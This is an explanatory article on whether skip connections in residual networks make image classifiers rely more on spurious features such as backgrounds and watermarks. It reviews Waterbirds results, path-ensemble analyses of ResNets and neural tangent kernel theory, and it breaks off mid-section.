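# Skip connections and reliance on spurious features in residual networks

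## Spurious features, VGG and ResNet

A residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network with skip connections, which carry the input of a group of layers around that group and add it to the group's output. The design dates from 2015 and was first used in image recognition. Skip connections are now a core part of both image networks and the transformers behind language models, as *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) notes. Image classifiers of every design tend to learn spurious features, which are cues that predict the label in the training images but fail elsewhere. Skip connections might increase this tendency because they open a direct path from simple patterns near the input to the final decision.

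### A bird and its background

The fault is easy to see in the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. A classifier that used only the background would therefore label 95% of the training pictures correctly. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

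Sagawa and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on these pictures, starting from weights learned on other photographs. It fitted the training set perfectly and scored 97.3% on average on new pictures, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The same thing happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men, and the network scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst combination of hair colour and gender.

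In Waterbirds, the background is a spurious feature, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. The bird's form and plumage are core features, which still predict the label when the background does not. Shortcut learning is training that leads a model to rely on spurious features at the expense of core ones. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the conditions in which the model is used. The background would be a good cue for a program that only had to sort pictures with the same 95% pattern.

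An ordinary test cannot expose reliance on a spurious feature, because the feature predicts the right answer in the test data too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position. The network was fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The paper adds that a convolutional network could not have made this mistake, because of its design. Architecture is therefore part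 of a network's inductive bias, its preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well. Skip connections could plausibly be part of that bias too.

Two properties of a feature help to explain which solution wins. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the training label, from availability, how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. If a feature z is positive for one class and negative for the other, its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label y:

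ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

By this measure, the background in Waterbirds has a predictivity of 0.95. Availability includes how much of the image a feature fills and how much computation it takes to recover. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on images of a circle and a square whose colours were both predictive of the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too heavily on its colour, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. In practice, predictivity and availability are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose with the correlation between the spurious cue and the true label.

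### A plain stack of layers

VGG and ResNet are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by learned weights and adds up the results, which produces a map of where one small pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps. Two layers of 3×3 filters cover 5×5 pixels and three cover 7×7, so later layers can respond to whole parts of an object, while the earliest can detect little more than edges, colours and fine texture. The classifier at the end of the network turns the last maps into a score for each label. A network's depth is the number of layers with learned weights.

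In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced VGG, named after their laboratory, Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. VGG is a plain network, meaning it has no skip connections. It is a stack of 3×3 convolutions with five pooling steps that shrink the feature maps, followed by three large fully connected layers. They tested depths from 11 to 19 layers on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Error fell as depth grew, then levelled off at 19 layers.

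In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. When the first layer detects a patch of blue, that information reaches the classifier only if every layer in between passes it on in some form.

### What the 2015 design solved

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a 56-layer plain network had a higher error on its training images than a 20-layer one. Overfitting cannot explain this, since an overfitted network does well on its training data. The deeper network also had enough capacity to match the shallower one, because some of its layers could be a copy of the 20-layer network while the rest passed their input on unchanged. Training failed to find a solution that good. The researchers suspected that a stack of nonlinear layers has trouble learning to leave its input unchanged.

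Their remedy was to make "leave it alone" the default. A residual block is a group of layers F whose output is added to its own input:

y = x + F(x)

If a block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. Adding the input to F's output introduces no new weights. At the few points where the feature maps change size, the skip connection pads the input with zeros or passes it through a simple projection.

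To test the idea, He and colleagues built plain networks modelled on VGG and added skip connections to them, changing nothing else. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images for which each network's top answer was wrong.

| Depth | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 layers | 28.54 | 25.03 |

At 18 layers, the plain and residual networks were equally accurate, though the residual network learned faster. Increasing the depth to 34 layers made the plain network less accurate and improved the residual network by almost three points.

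Each row of the table pairs two networks that differ only in whether they have skip connections. VGG and ResNet differ in other ways too. VGG-19 needs 19.6 billion multiplications and additions per picture, compared with 3.6 billion for either 34-layer network in the table. It also ends in three fully connected layers where ResNet has one, and the original VGG lacked batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's output that He and colleagues used throughout. If VGG and ResNet differ in their reliance on spurious features, any of these differences could be responsible.

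Researchers still disagree about why deep plain networks train badly. A popular explanation is the vanishing gradient, in which the correction signal that training sends backwards through the layers fades before it reaches the early ones. He and colleagues thought this unlikely, because with batch normalisation the signal in their plain networks stayed at a healthy size. Liu and Goh (2025), in *ResNet*, blame vanishing gradients. When they removed the skip connections from an 18-layer ResNet, its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, fell from 89.9% to 86.0%. Whatever the cause, removing skip connections can make a network worse at its task in general, and such a network may fail on unusual pictures for reasons unrelated to spurious features.

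The literature uses "shortcut" in two senses. He and colleagues called a skip connection a "shortcut connection", and their follow-up, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, uses "skip connection" and "shortcut" interchangeably. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a bad decision rule. From here on, "skip connection" refers to the network connection, "spurious feature" refers to the misleading cue, and "shortcut" appears only in the phrase "shortcut learning" and in titles.

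### How to measure reliance

Accuracy on an ordinary test set says little about reliance, so researchers change either the training data or the test.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, change the training data. They train the same architecture twice, once on clean data and once on data with a skew, a planted correlation between a spurious feature and the label. They then test both copies on clean data. The difference is the excess clean error:

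excess clean error = error after skewed training − error after clean training

A network that gets 5% of clean pictures wrong after clean training and 20% wrong after skewed training has an excess clean error of 15 points. The experiments use three kinds of skew. The watermark skew blends a small handwritten digit that matches the class into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. The background skew is the one in Waterbirds, and the third skew uses CelebA portraits selected so that hair colour correlates with gender. Skewed pictures replace either 15 in 16 or 127 in 128 of the clean ones, so the correlation is never complete.

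This measure suits comparisons between architectures because it subtracts the error a network would have made anyway. Tsoy and Konstantinov compared several networks, including VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and found that VGG-11, which has no skip connections, had a larger excess error than ResNet-18 in most settings. But the measure can't distinguish between a network that learned the watermark, one that failed to learn the object, and one that did both. It also requires a clean version of the data, which researchers have only when they control the skew.

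Worst-group accuracy can be measured without a second training run. Sagawa and colleagues divide the pictures into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report accuracy on the group where the network does worst. Waterbirds and CelebA are still standard tests, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports the measure on both. Worst-group accuracy is a rough guide to reliance on the spurious feature, because a network that has seen only 56 waterbirds on land may do badly on them partly for lack of examples. In the 2025 paper, most existing methods also lost a good deal of their worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the small group changed. Some of the original Waterbirds labels are wrong, but a corrected version exists.

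A cue-conflict test puts two cues for different answers into one picture. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a cat the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 put 63.9% on "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest on a lemur and a black swan. Over many such pictures, researchers count the answers that match the shape (n_s) and those that match the texture (n_t), and compute

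shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% of answers matching the shape and 2% the texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When the convolutional networks in their study could choose any label they knew, they named the shape in just 4% of the standard conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither cue. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the texture in these pictures covers a wide area and includes colour and bits of outline, which gives it an advantage over shape. Texture is also not always spurious, since an elephant's skin is good evidence of an elephant in ordinary photographs. A cue-conflict score is the least direct evidence of shortcut learning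 among the measures here.

The best possible classifier would also give some weight to a cue that is often right, so Hermann and colleagues use that classifier as a baseline. They subtract its reliance on the cue from the network's and count only the remainder as bias.

### The case against skip connections

Suppose a watermark, colour or background texture predicts the training label. The early layers of any convolutional network can detect it. In VGG, the signal must then pass through every later layer, and each may transform or lose it. Keeping it intact is hard if He and colleagues were right that stacked layers have trouble copying their input. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to its input, so the early signal can arrive near the classifier with little further processing. He and colleagues' 2016 paper showed that, in the simplest case, the input to a late block is the input to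 an early block plus everything the blocks in between have added. This makes the cue highly available, so the network learns to use it quickly. The error then falls, and little is left to drive learning of the core feature, which takes more layers to compute. On this account, a ResNet should rely on simple spurious features more than the same network without skip connections.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*. They argue that skip connections hold back abstraction by "injecting an echo of shallower representations into deeper layers". However, they studied networks that learn by reconstructing or generating images, and they did not test for spurious features.

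Skip connections do not force a network into shortcut learning, since ResNets can be trained to avoid it with every skip connection in place. Sagawa and colleagues raised their ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 60.0% to 84.6% by using a training method that targeted that group and a strong penalty on large weights. Geirhos and Michaelis trained a ResNet-50 to rely on shape by using images with altered textures. Two hypotheses remain, and they are easy to confuse. The stronger is that skip connections make a network rely more on spurious features than it would without them under the same training. The weaker is that they provide a route that makes such reliance possible or easier, which training may or may not use.

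There are reasons to doubt even the weaker claim. The addition preserves whatever the early layers compute, useful or not, and a later block can learn an F that cancels part of x. Skip connections also make deep networks easier to train, which could help them learn the core features that need many layers.

Three questions need evidence. Do skip connections carry low-level cues to the late layers of a trained network? Do networks with skip connections rely on such cues more than networks without them, after accounting for differences in general accuracy? If so, are the skip connections the reason? Comparing VGG with ResNet can help answer only the second question. Answering the third requires matched pairs of networks, or experiments that weaken the skip connections and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

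## How early features reach the classifier

The argument that skip connections promote shortcut learning depends on early features reaching the classifier with little further processing. In an idealised residual network, this follows from the algebra. But real networks have pooling, projections and nonlinear steps between the early layers and the classifier, and later blocks can overwrite the early features.

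### The last representation is a sum

Let x₀ be the feature maps that enter the first residual block, and xᵢ the maps that leave block i. Each block adds its output to its input, so three blocks compute:

x₁ = x₀ + F₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + F₂(x₁)

x₃ = x₂ + F₃(x₂)

Substituting each line into the next gives x₃ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + F₃(x₂). With n blocks, the last representation equals the first plus every block's output:

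xₙ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

He and colleagues (2016) contrast this sum with a plain network, where the last representation is roughly x₀ multiplied by one weight matrix after another. A signal is lost if any matrix in that product maps it to zero, whereas x₀ survives in the sum unless some block outputs its negative. This requires the skip connections to carry their input at full strength. If each one halved it, x₀ would be 1/256 of its original size after eight blocks.

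The classifier at the end of a ResNet is linear. It averages each feature map over all positions, multiplies the averages by weights and adds up the results. Each class score is therefore the sum of one part from x₀ and one from each block. A first-layer detector for blue could add to the score for "waterbird" without any later layer relaying it. However, the classifier has only one weight per map for each class. If x₀ stores blue in map 7 and a later block adds something else to the same map, the classifier can't weight the two separately.

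### Eight paths through three blocks

The terms of the sum overlap, because x₁ and x₂ themselves contain x₀. Written entirely in terms of x₀, the output of three blocks is:

x₃ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) + F₃(x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)))

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) interpret this expression as a collection of paths. At each block, a signal can go through F or take the skip connection, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths.

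| Blocks entered | Routes | Number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | skip everything | 1 |
| 1 | F₁, F₂ or F₃ alone | 3 |
| 2 | F₁ then F₂, F₁ then F₃, F₂ then F₃ | 3 |
| 3 | F₁, F₂, F₃ in turn | 1 |

Each residual block doubles the number of paths through the network, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Of these, n! / (k!(n − k)!) go through exactly k blocks and skip the rest. ResNet-18 has eight blocks and 256 paths, 37 of which go through two blocks or fewer. A network without skip connections has only one path, which goes through every layer.

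Each of the eight paths is a route through the network, but it does not correspond to a separate part of the output. F contains nonlinear steps, so F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) does not split into F₂(x₀) + F₂(F₁(x₀)). If each F were linear, the output would be the sum of eight separate terms, one for each path.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested this picture by deleting parts of trained networks. They trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, deleted one block at a time while keeping its skip connection, and measured the error without retraining. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer network in the style of VGG, with 128 maps in every layer so that they could remove any layer without a mismatch in the number of maps. Deleting any single layer from the VGG network raised its error to about 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Deleting a block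 from the ResNet barely changed the error, except at the blocks where the maps shrink, where it rose modestly. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

The number of paths through each network helps explain the contrast. A VGG network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it. Deleting a residual block removes only the half of the paths that pass through that block. After ten deletions, one path in 1,024 remained, and the ResNet's error was about 20%. Its performance collapsed after twenty. When Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of blocks, putting later transformations ahead of earlier ones, the error again rose gradually with the amount of shuffling.

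The two networks also differ in depth. A layer in a 15-layer network does a larger share of the computation than a block in a 110-layer one, so the VGG network may be fragile partly because it is shallow. The experiment does establish that the later blocks of a deep ResNet can still function when part of their usual input is missing.

Path length also affects training. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. Veit and colleagues sent the gradient, or correction signal, backwards along randomly chosen single paths and measured how much reached the input. The amount shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. When they multiplied it by the number of paths of each length, almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To check this, they trained a new network that used 23 randomly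 chosen blocks for each batch of pictures, so that its paths averaged 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These paths are short for a 110-layer network, but each block contains two layers, so they are still 10 to 34 layers deep. VGG-19, by comparison, has 19 layers in total. Paths of fewer than five blocks contributed little because there are few of them. The finding therefore only weakly supports the idea that training works mainly through the shallowest features. Very short paths could matter more in ResNet-18, where they make up a much larger share of the total.

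Veit and colleagues compare the paths to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, but the comparison is loose. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ImageNet pictures through a trained ResNet-18 under all 256 combinations of blocks switched on and off. When they averaged the 256 outputs, the top label matched the full network's for only 0.6% of the pictures.

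They then divided the output exactly into the effects of single blocks and the joint effects of groups. If v is a class score with only the listed blocks switched on, the joint effect of blocks 1 and 2 is whatever they add together beyond what each adds alone:

joint effect = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

Larger groups follow the same pattern. Groups of five blocks had the largest combined effect in ResNet-18, and groups of ten out of sixteen in ResNet-34. Yan and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, if every block's output is scaled by a small factor λ, the joint effect of k blocks shrinks at least as fast as λᵏ. A ResNet whose blocks made only tiny changes would therefore behave much more like a simple sum, but the networks they tested were far from this.

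The effect of a blue background detected in the first layer on the network's answer therefore depends on how the blocks act together. Some of the measured interaction may be an artefact, since switching off half of an 18-layer network gives the remaining blocks inputs unlike any from training. Other researchers have given the ensemble view a more formal basis. *On residual network depth* (2025) derives an expansion in which adding blocks is like adding members to a mixture of models, and researchers have used kernel theory to prove one version of the view.

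### The direct path in ResNet-18

The unrolled sum is exact only if every skip connection passes its input on unchanged and nothing acts on the total after the addition. ResNet-18, the smallest standard ResNet, meets neither condition. The table shows how a 224 × 224 pixel image passes through the network in PyTorch's widely used implementation, *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*.

| Step | Map size | Number of maps |
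|---|---|---|
| 7×7 convolution, moving 2 pixels at a time | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| 3×3 max pooling, moving 2 positions at a time | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 28 × 28 | 128 |
| Blocks 5 and 6 | 14 × 14 | 256 |
| Blocks 7 and 8 | 7 × 7 | 512 |
| Average over positions, then linear classifier | – | 1,000 scores |

No skip connection bypasses the opening convolution or the pooling. The convolution detects 64 simple patterns, and the pooling keeps only the strongest response in each 3×3 neighbourhood. The first block therefore receives a record of where simple patterns occur, with some of the detail gone.

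A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, follows each addition. It doesn't change a feature that a block leaves alone, because the previous ReLU has already made the value zero or positive. Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2016 that the sum falls below zero only when the block's output is strongly negative, which became less common during training in a 164-layer network but was more frequent with 1,000 layers. The ReLU does make features easier to erase, because a block can cancel x by outputting −x or anything lower, whereas without the ReLU it would have to output exactly −x.

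In PyTorch's version, the skip connections at blocks 3, 5 and 7, where the maps halve in width and double in number, are projections made up of a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. The convolution mixes the existing maps into new ones at each position and keeps only every other position in each direction. In their 2015 comparison of plain and residual networks, He and colleagues used zero padding instead. With zero padding, the original 64 maps can reach the end as 64 of the final 512 without any learned mixing, so early features have a more direct route than in PyTorch's version.

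The most direct route through PyTorch's ResNet-18 skips all eight blocks. It consists of the opening convolution, the pooling and the three projections. A formula from Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the width of the patch that each of its outputs depends on. A layer with a filter of width k adds k − 1, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers before it:

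width = 1 + (7 − 1) × 1 + (3 − 1) × 2 = 11 pixels

The projections don't widen the patches, because their filters cover a single position, but they do affect the spacing between them. The path has five layers with a step of 2, so neighbouring patches are 2⁵ = 32 pixels apart, and a picture 224 pixels wide fits 224 / 32 = 7 of them across. The path therefore depends on 7 × 7 = 49 patches of 11 × 11 pixels.

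With pixels numbered from 0, the patches are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192 in each direction. Those along the top and left extend past the edge of the picture, so only six of their eleven rows or columns are inside it. The patches are 21 pixels apart, and the last 26 pixels on the right and at the bottom are outside every patch. The patches cover 6 + 6 × 11 = 72 of the 224 pixels along each side, or about 10% of the picture's area.

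This path could detect a colour or fine texture that fills much of the picture, because it would appear in many patches and survive the averaging. For example, the path could detect the water behind a waterbird if its colour or ripples distinguish it from a forest. Because the path has four layers with learned weights, it can also recognise combinations within a patch, such as blue next to white.

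Whether this path could detect a watermark depends on the mark's size and position. A logo that fits within the bottom 26 rows or a gap between patches would not affect it. A larger logo would overlap some patches, and the path might detect a stroke or an edge but not the whole symbol. The path also could not recognise a shape much wider than 11 pixels, because no patch would contain the whole shape and the final averaging discards the positions of the patches.

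Other paths have a much wider reach. The same formula gives these widths:

| Blocks entered | Width of patch |
|---|---|
| None | 11 pixels |
| Block 1 only | 27 pixels |
| Block 8 only | 139 pixels |
| All eight | 435 pixels, wider than the picture |

A path that skips seven of the eight blocks can still cover a whole watermark or a large part of a bird if the remaining block is a late one, because late blocks work on maps where neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart. VGG-16 has only one path through its convolutional layers, and it covers 212 pixels, according to Araujo and colleagues' figures. That path could still learn to behave like a narrower one if training gave weight only to the centre of each filter.

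Within any patch, pixels near the centre have more influence than those at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field*, estimate that the width of the influential area grows with the square root of the number of layers on a path. The most common paths enter half the blocks, so their influential area is about 71% (1/√2) as wide as the longest path's. By this estimate, skip connections shift a network towards using smaller areas of the picture. But the calculation counts every path equally, and training can make some paths much stronger than others.

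### What blocks do with their input

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) offers an explanation of why removing a block does so little harm to a ResNet. It proposes that all the blocks in a stage, which is a run of blocks with feature maps of the same size, work on a single set of features. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature and the later ones improve it. New kinds of feature appear only at the projections between stages. If a block is removed, the next one receives a slightly worse version of the input it needs. In VGG, each layer computes a new set of features, so removing one gives the next layer the wrong kind of input.

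If this is right, a block's estimate of a feature should be correct on average, and its errors should shrink from block to block. Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet images through a 50-layer ResNet and found this pattern in the first three of its four stages. In the last stage, the early estimates were too low. An average error near zero is weak evidence, though, because batch normalisation may keep a block's average output close to zero anyway, as the paper notes.

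Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explain why training would produce this kind of refinement. If h is a block's input and L the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, then for a small block output F(h):

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The loss falls when the last term is negative, which happens when F(h) points against the gradient. Training therefore favours blocks that each move the representation slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, every block's output pointed against the gradient on average, most strongly in the later blocks.

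In a ten-block network whose feature maps stayed the same size throughout, the first few blocks made changes up to twice the size of their input. Deleting these blocks ruined the network's accuracy, while deleting most of the later ones had little effect. The later blocks mainly corrected borderline cases, where a small change in probability was enough to change the predicted class.

Refinement may therefore amplify a spurious feature instead of replacing it. If colour already separates the classes in the early maps, strengthening the colour signal may be the easiest way for later blocks to reduce the training error. This remains a prediction, because Jastrzębski and colleagues did not plant any spurious cues. The same process would also strengthen a core feature once an early block had a rough version of it.

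Individual feature maps can become more selective from one block to the next. In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) collected the nine ImageNet pictures that most strongly activated a given map after each block of a 50-layer ResNet. For one map in the last stage, the nine included one tandem bicycle after the first block, six after the second and nine after the third. Another map came to respond only to men in suits, and a closer look suggested that it was reacting to their collars, a small local detail that usually accompanies a man in a suit. Chu and colleagues chose the bicycle example by hand and the collar example at random. They examined only a few maps, and could not follow any across a projection because the maps on either side did not correspond.

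Other evidence suggests that a trained ResNet discards much of what it could pass on. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, examined every map in seven of the eight blocks of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. For each map, he generated one image that strongly activated the skip connection's side of the addition and another that strongly activated the block's side, then compared the map's responses after the addition:

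mix ratio = response to the skip side's image / response to the block side's image

A high ratio means the old feature passes through, a ratio near 1 means the old and new features mix, and a low ratio means the block overwrites its input. The blocks with projections mostly overwrote their input, which fits the claim that new features appear between stages. The other blocks did some of each, except the last, where every map had a ratio below 0.25, the lowest range. Features in the last block's input often resembled those in its output, so the block may have been replacing them with better versions.

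In this network, a simple early feature would have to pass through three projections and a final block, all of which tend to overwrite it. The architecture includes a direct path, but the trained network makes little use of it, perhaps because doing so helps little on ImageNet. Longon also found maps that combined a small version of a pattern from the skip connection with a larger version from the block, which would help the network recognise an object at different sizes. Passing earlier features forward can therefore support core features as well as spurious ones.

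### A skip connection that left half the network unused

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured how useful each layer's features are for the final task. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's output without changing the network. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, they averaged each feature map over its positions, as the network's own classifier does, and trained a probe after every block. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Early features alone are poor predictors of which of 1,000 kinds of object is in a photograph, so a classifier gains little by relying on them. If a colour or watermark predicted the label 95% of the time, a probe on the early maps might do almost as well as one at the end, and the classifier would gain more from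 early features.

In the same paper, Alain and Bengio built a fully connected network with 128 layers to classify handwritten digits, deliberately making it too deep to train in the ordinary way. They then added one skip connection that bypassed the first 64 layers. The network now learned the task through this connection, but probes taken after 2,000 training steps found no useful signal in the bypassed layers. Those layers had nonzero weights but contributed nothing, and the problem was not visible from the falling error.

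This is the clearest example here of a skip connection allowing training to succeed without using deeper processing, but it is an extreme one. Each skip connection in a ResNet bypasses two or three layers instead of 64, and the falling probe errors show that the blocks do learn useful features. Alain and Bengio stress that they meant their example to demonstrate the probes, not to argue against skip connections. The digits also contained no spurious feature, so the bypass did not lead the network to a bad rule.

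### Present at the classifier, or used by it

A deeper layer cannot contain more information about a picture's label than the layers it draws on. Probes do better on deep layers because the information there is in a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. Skip connections can keep a simple cue in the easily readable form it already has in the early layers.

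Even a readable cue may have no effect on the answer. Let z be the final representation after averaging, and let the score for class c be w_c · z + b_c, where w_c and b_c are learned. Suppose that adding a watermark to a picture changes z by δ. The gap between the scores for classes a and b then changes by:

(w_a − w_b) · δ

A watermark in the input reaches the classifier if it changes the features that the classifier receives. It affects the choice between two classes only if the classifier's weights turn that change into a difference between the two classes' scores. Skip connections can help preserve the change through the residual blocks, but the weights depend on what the network learned from its training data. A probe trained to detect the watermark learns its own weights, so it can succeed even when the watermark has no effect on the classifier's choice.

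## What kernel theory predicts about the features ResNets favour

Training determines which of the features that reach the classifier affect its answers. Nobody can calculate which ones from an ordinary network's architecture alone, but the calculation becomes possible when the layers are extremely wide, meaning they have a huge number of feature maps. Researchers have done it for such networks with and without skip connections. In these idealised networks, skip connections hardly change the preference for simple functions but strengthen the preference for small, local patterns.

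### How a very wide network learns

Let f(x) be the score that a network gives to picture x. A training step on another picture, x′, changes the network's parameters slightly, which also changes the score of x. The size of that change depends on how far the two scores respond to the same parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

K(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

K is the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and under this one, two pictures are similar if training on one changes the network's score for the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it for fully connected networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed formula that depends on the architecture, and that K stays constant throughout training. Training then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts a new picture's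 label by combining the labels of the training pictures according to their similarity to it. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves this equivalence for fully trained ReLU networks that are wide enough.

A fixed kernel splits the task into parts that the network learns independently. Each part is an eigenfunction, a particular pattern of scores across all possible pictures, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. If training reduces the squared error, the fraction of an eigenfunction still unlearned after time t is:

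e^(−λt)

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that a network learns each eigenfunction of its kernel at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue. For example, if two eigenfunctions have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, less than 1% of the first remains unlearned at t = 5, compared with 95% of the second. A feature that matches eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues is therefore highly available.

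### Spurious features and large eigenvalues

Hermann and colleagues had already used the kernel of a two-layer network to study availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* makes the link to spurious features for a linear network, which has no ReLUs, trained on data that fall into clusters. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds on water would form a large cluster and waterbirds on land a small one. Each eigenfunction of a linear network measures how far an input lies in one direction. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the direction of cluster k has the eigenvalue:

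λₖ = σ² + πₖmₖ²

Here σ² is the average variance within the clusters, πₖ is cluster k's share of the training data, and mₖ is the distance of its centre from zero. If the variance is 0.1 and two clusters with centres at a distance of 1 hold 45% and 5% of the data, their eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15. The network therefore learns the large cluster's direction almost four times as fast as the small one's.

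Longer training does not remove the imbalance. When the squared error has reached its minimum, the weight on each direction has the size:

wₖ = πₖmₖ / (σ² + πₖmₖ²)

In the same example, the weights are 0.82 for the large cluster and 0.33 for the small one. If the pictures within each cluster were identical, both weights would be 1, so the lasting advantage of the common combination comes from variation within the clusters.

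The paper then tests the idea on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It measures the availability of a label g, a list of +1s and −1s for 500 training pictures, as:

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Availability is high when the label lines up with eigenfunctions that have large eigenvalues. For Waterbirds, the researchers compared the true label with a spurious one that counts only waterbirds on water as waterbirds. After 1,000 training steps, the spurious label's availability was 0.015 higher, but the variation across five runs was ±0.045. The difference was clearer when they trained with squared error, at 0.018 ± 0.008. The comparison is also partly circular, because they chose the spurious label by looking at the network's predictions.

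Other tests in the paper support the measure. Enlarging a patch in the corner of handwritten digit images from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels made the patch more available to a two-layer network. When a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, a label tied to the animals' colour was more available than the true label. Pretraining on ImageNet reversed this order.

The measure failed in one case. The researchers shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The network first learned to call every bird a landbird, the more common class. From that stage on, the background was less available than the true label, yet the network's final predictions matched the background more closely than the true label. So the feature a network learns first is not always the one it ends up relying on.

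None of these tests compares networks with and without skip connections. That comparison requires the formula for K in each kind of network.

### Fully connected networks

Researchers first worked out the effect of skip connections in fully connected networks. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Each has a frequency k, which describes how rapidly the score varies as one input gradually changes into another. A rule that gives similar pictures similar scores has a low frequency. Even a rule that detects fine texture can have a low frequency, because k does not describe the detail within a picture.

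Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, proved that the eigenvalues of a fully connected residual network's neural tangent kernel shrink with frequency k in proportion to k⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of input values. The eigenvalues for a plain fully connected network shrink at the same rate, so both networks have the same bias towards simple functions, if simple means low in frequency.

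The two kernels do respond differently to depth. Belfer and colleagues multiplied each block's output by a factor α before adding it to the input:

y = x + αF(x)

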